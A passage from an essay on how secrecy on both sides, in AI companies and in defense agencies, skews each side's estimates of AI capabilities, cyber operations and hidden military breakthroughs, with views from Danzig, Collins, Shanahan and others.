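AI company staff know how their unreleased models perform, how much computing power they use and which research methods have failed. Cleared defense officials know more about enemy radars, submarine tracking and hidden access to foreign networks. Danzig worries that companies selling models to the Pentagon at arm's length cannot see how it uses them. He also says senior officials have far too little AI expertise. Even when the two groups talk, they may misunderstand each other. Collins said a huge part of his White House job was translating between the languages of Silicon Valley and national security.

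Secrecy can lead each side to underestimate the other's subject. Analysts who see only public models may think AI is less capable than it is, and AI researchers may think submarines are easier to find than they are. But secrecy can also push estimates the other way. Scholars such as Gartzke and Maschmeyer have to study cyber operations that became public, and an operation that is still working is less likely to be among them, so the public record could make hacking look weaker than it is. AI companies may also be keeping disappointments secret. In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner write that the leading laboratories are more uncertain than they have publicly admitted.

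Neither side can see everything that rival countries are doing. Generous and colleagues warn that the absence of any announced military breakthrough from AI should not reassure anyone, because a country that had one would hide it. This is true, but there would also be no announcement if no country had made a breakthrough, so the absence supports neither forecast.

A few people have experience with both defense research and AI companies. Jason Pruet was a guest scientist at Los Alamos when he co-wrote the paper with Generous, and he later wrote about AI and international security for OpenAI. Someone with access to both government and company secrets could make a better estimate than most, but secrecy laws and company confidentiality rules could prevent them from publishing their evidence.
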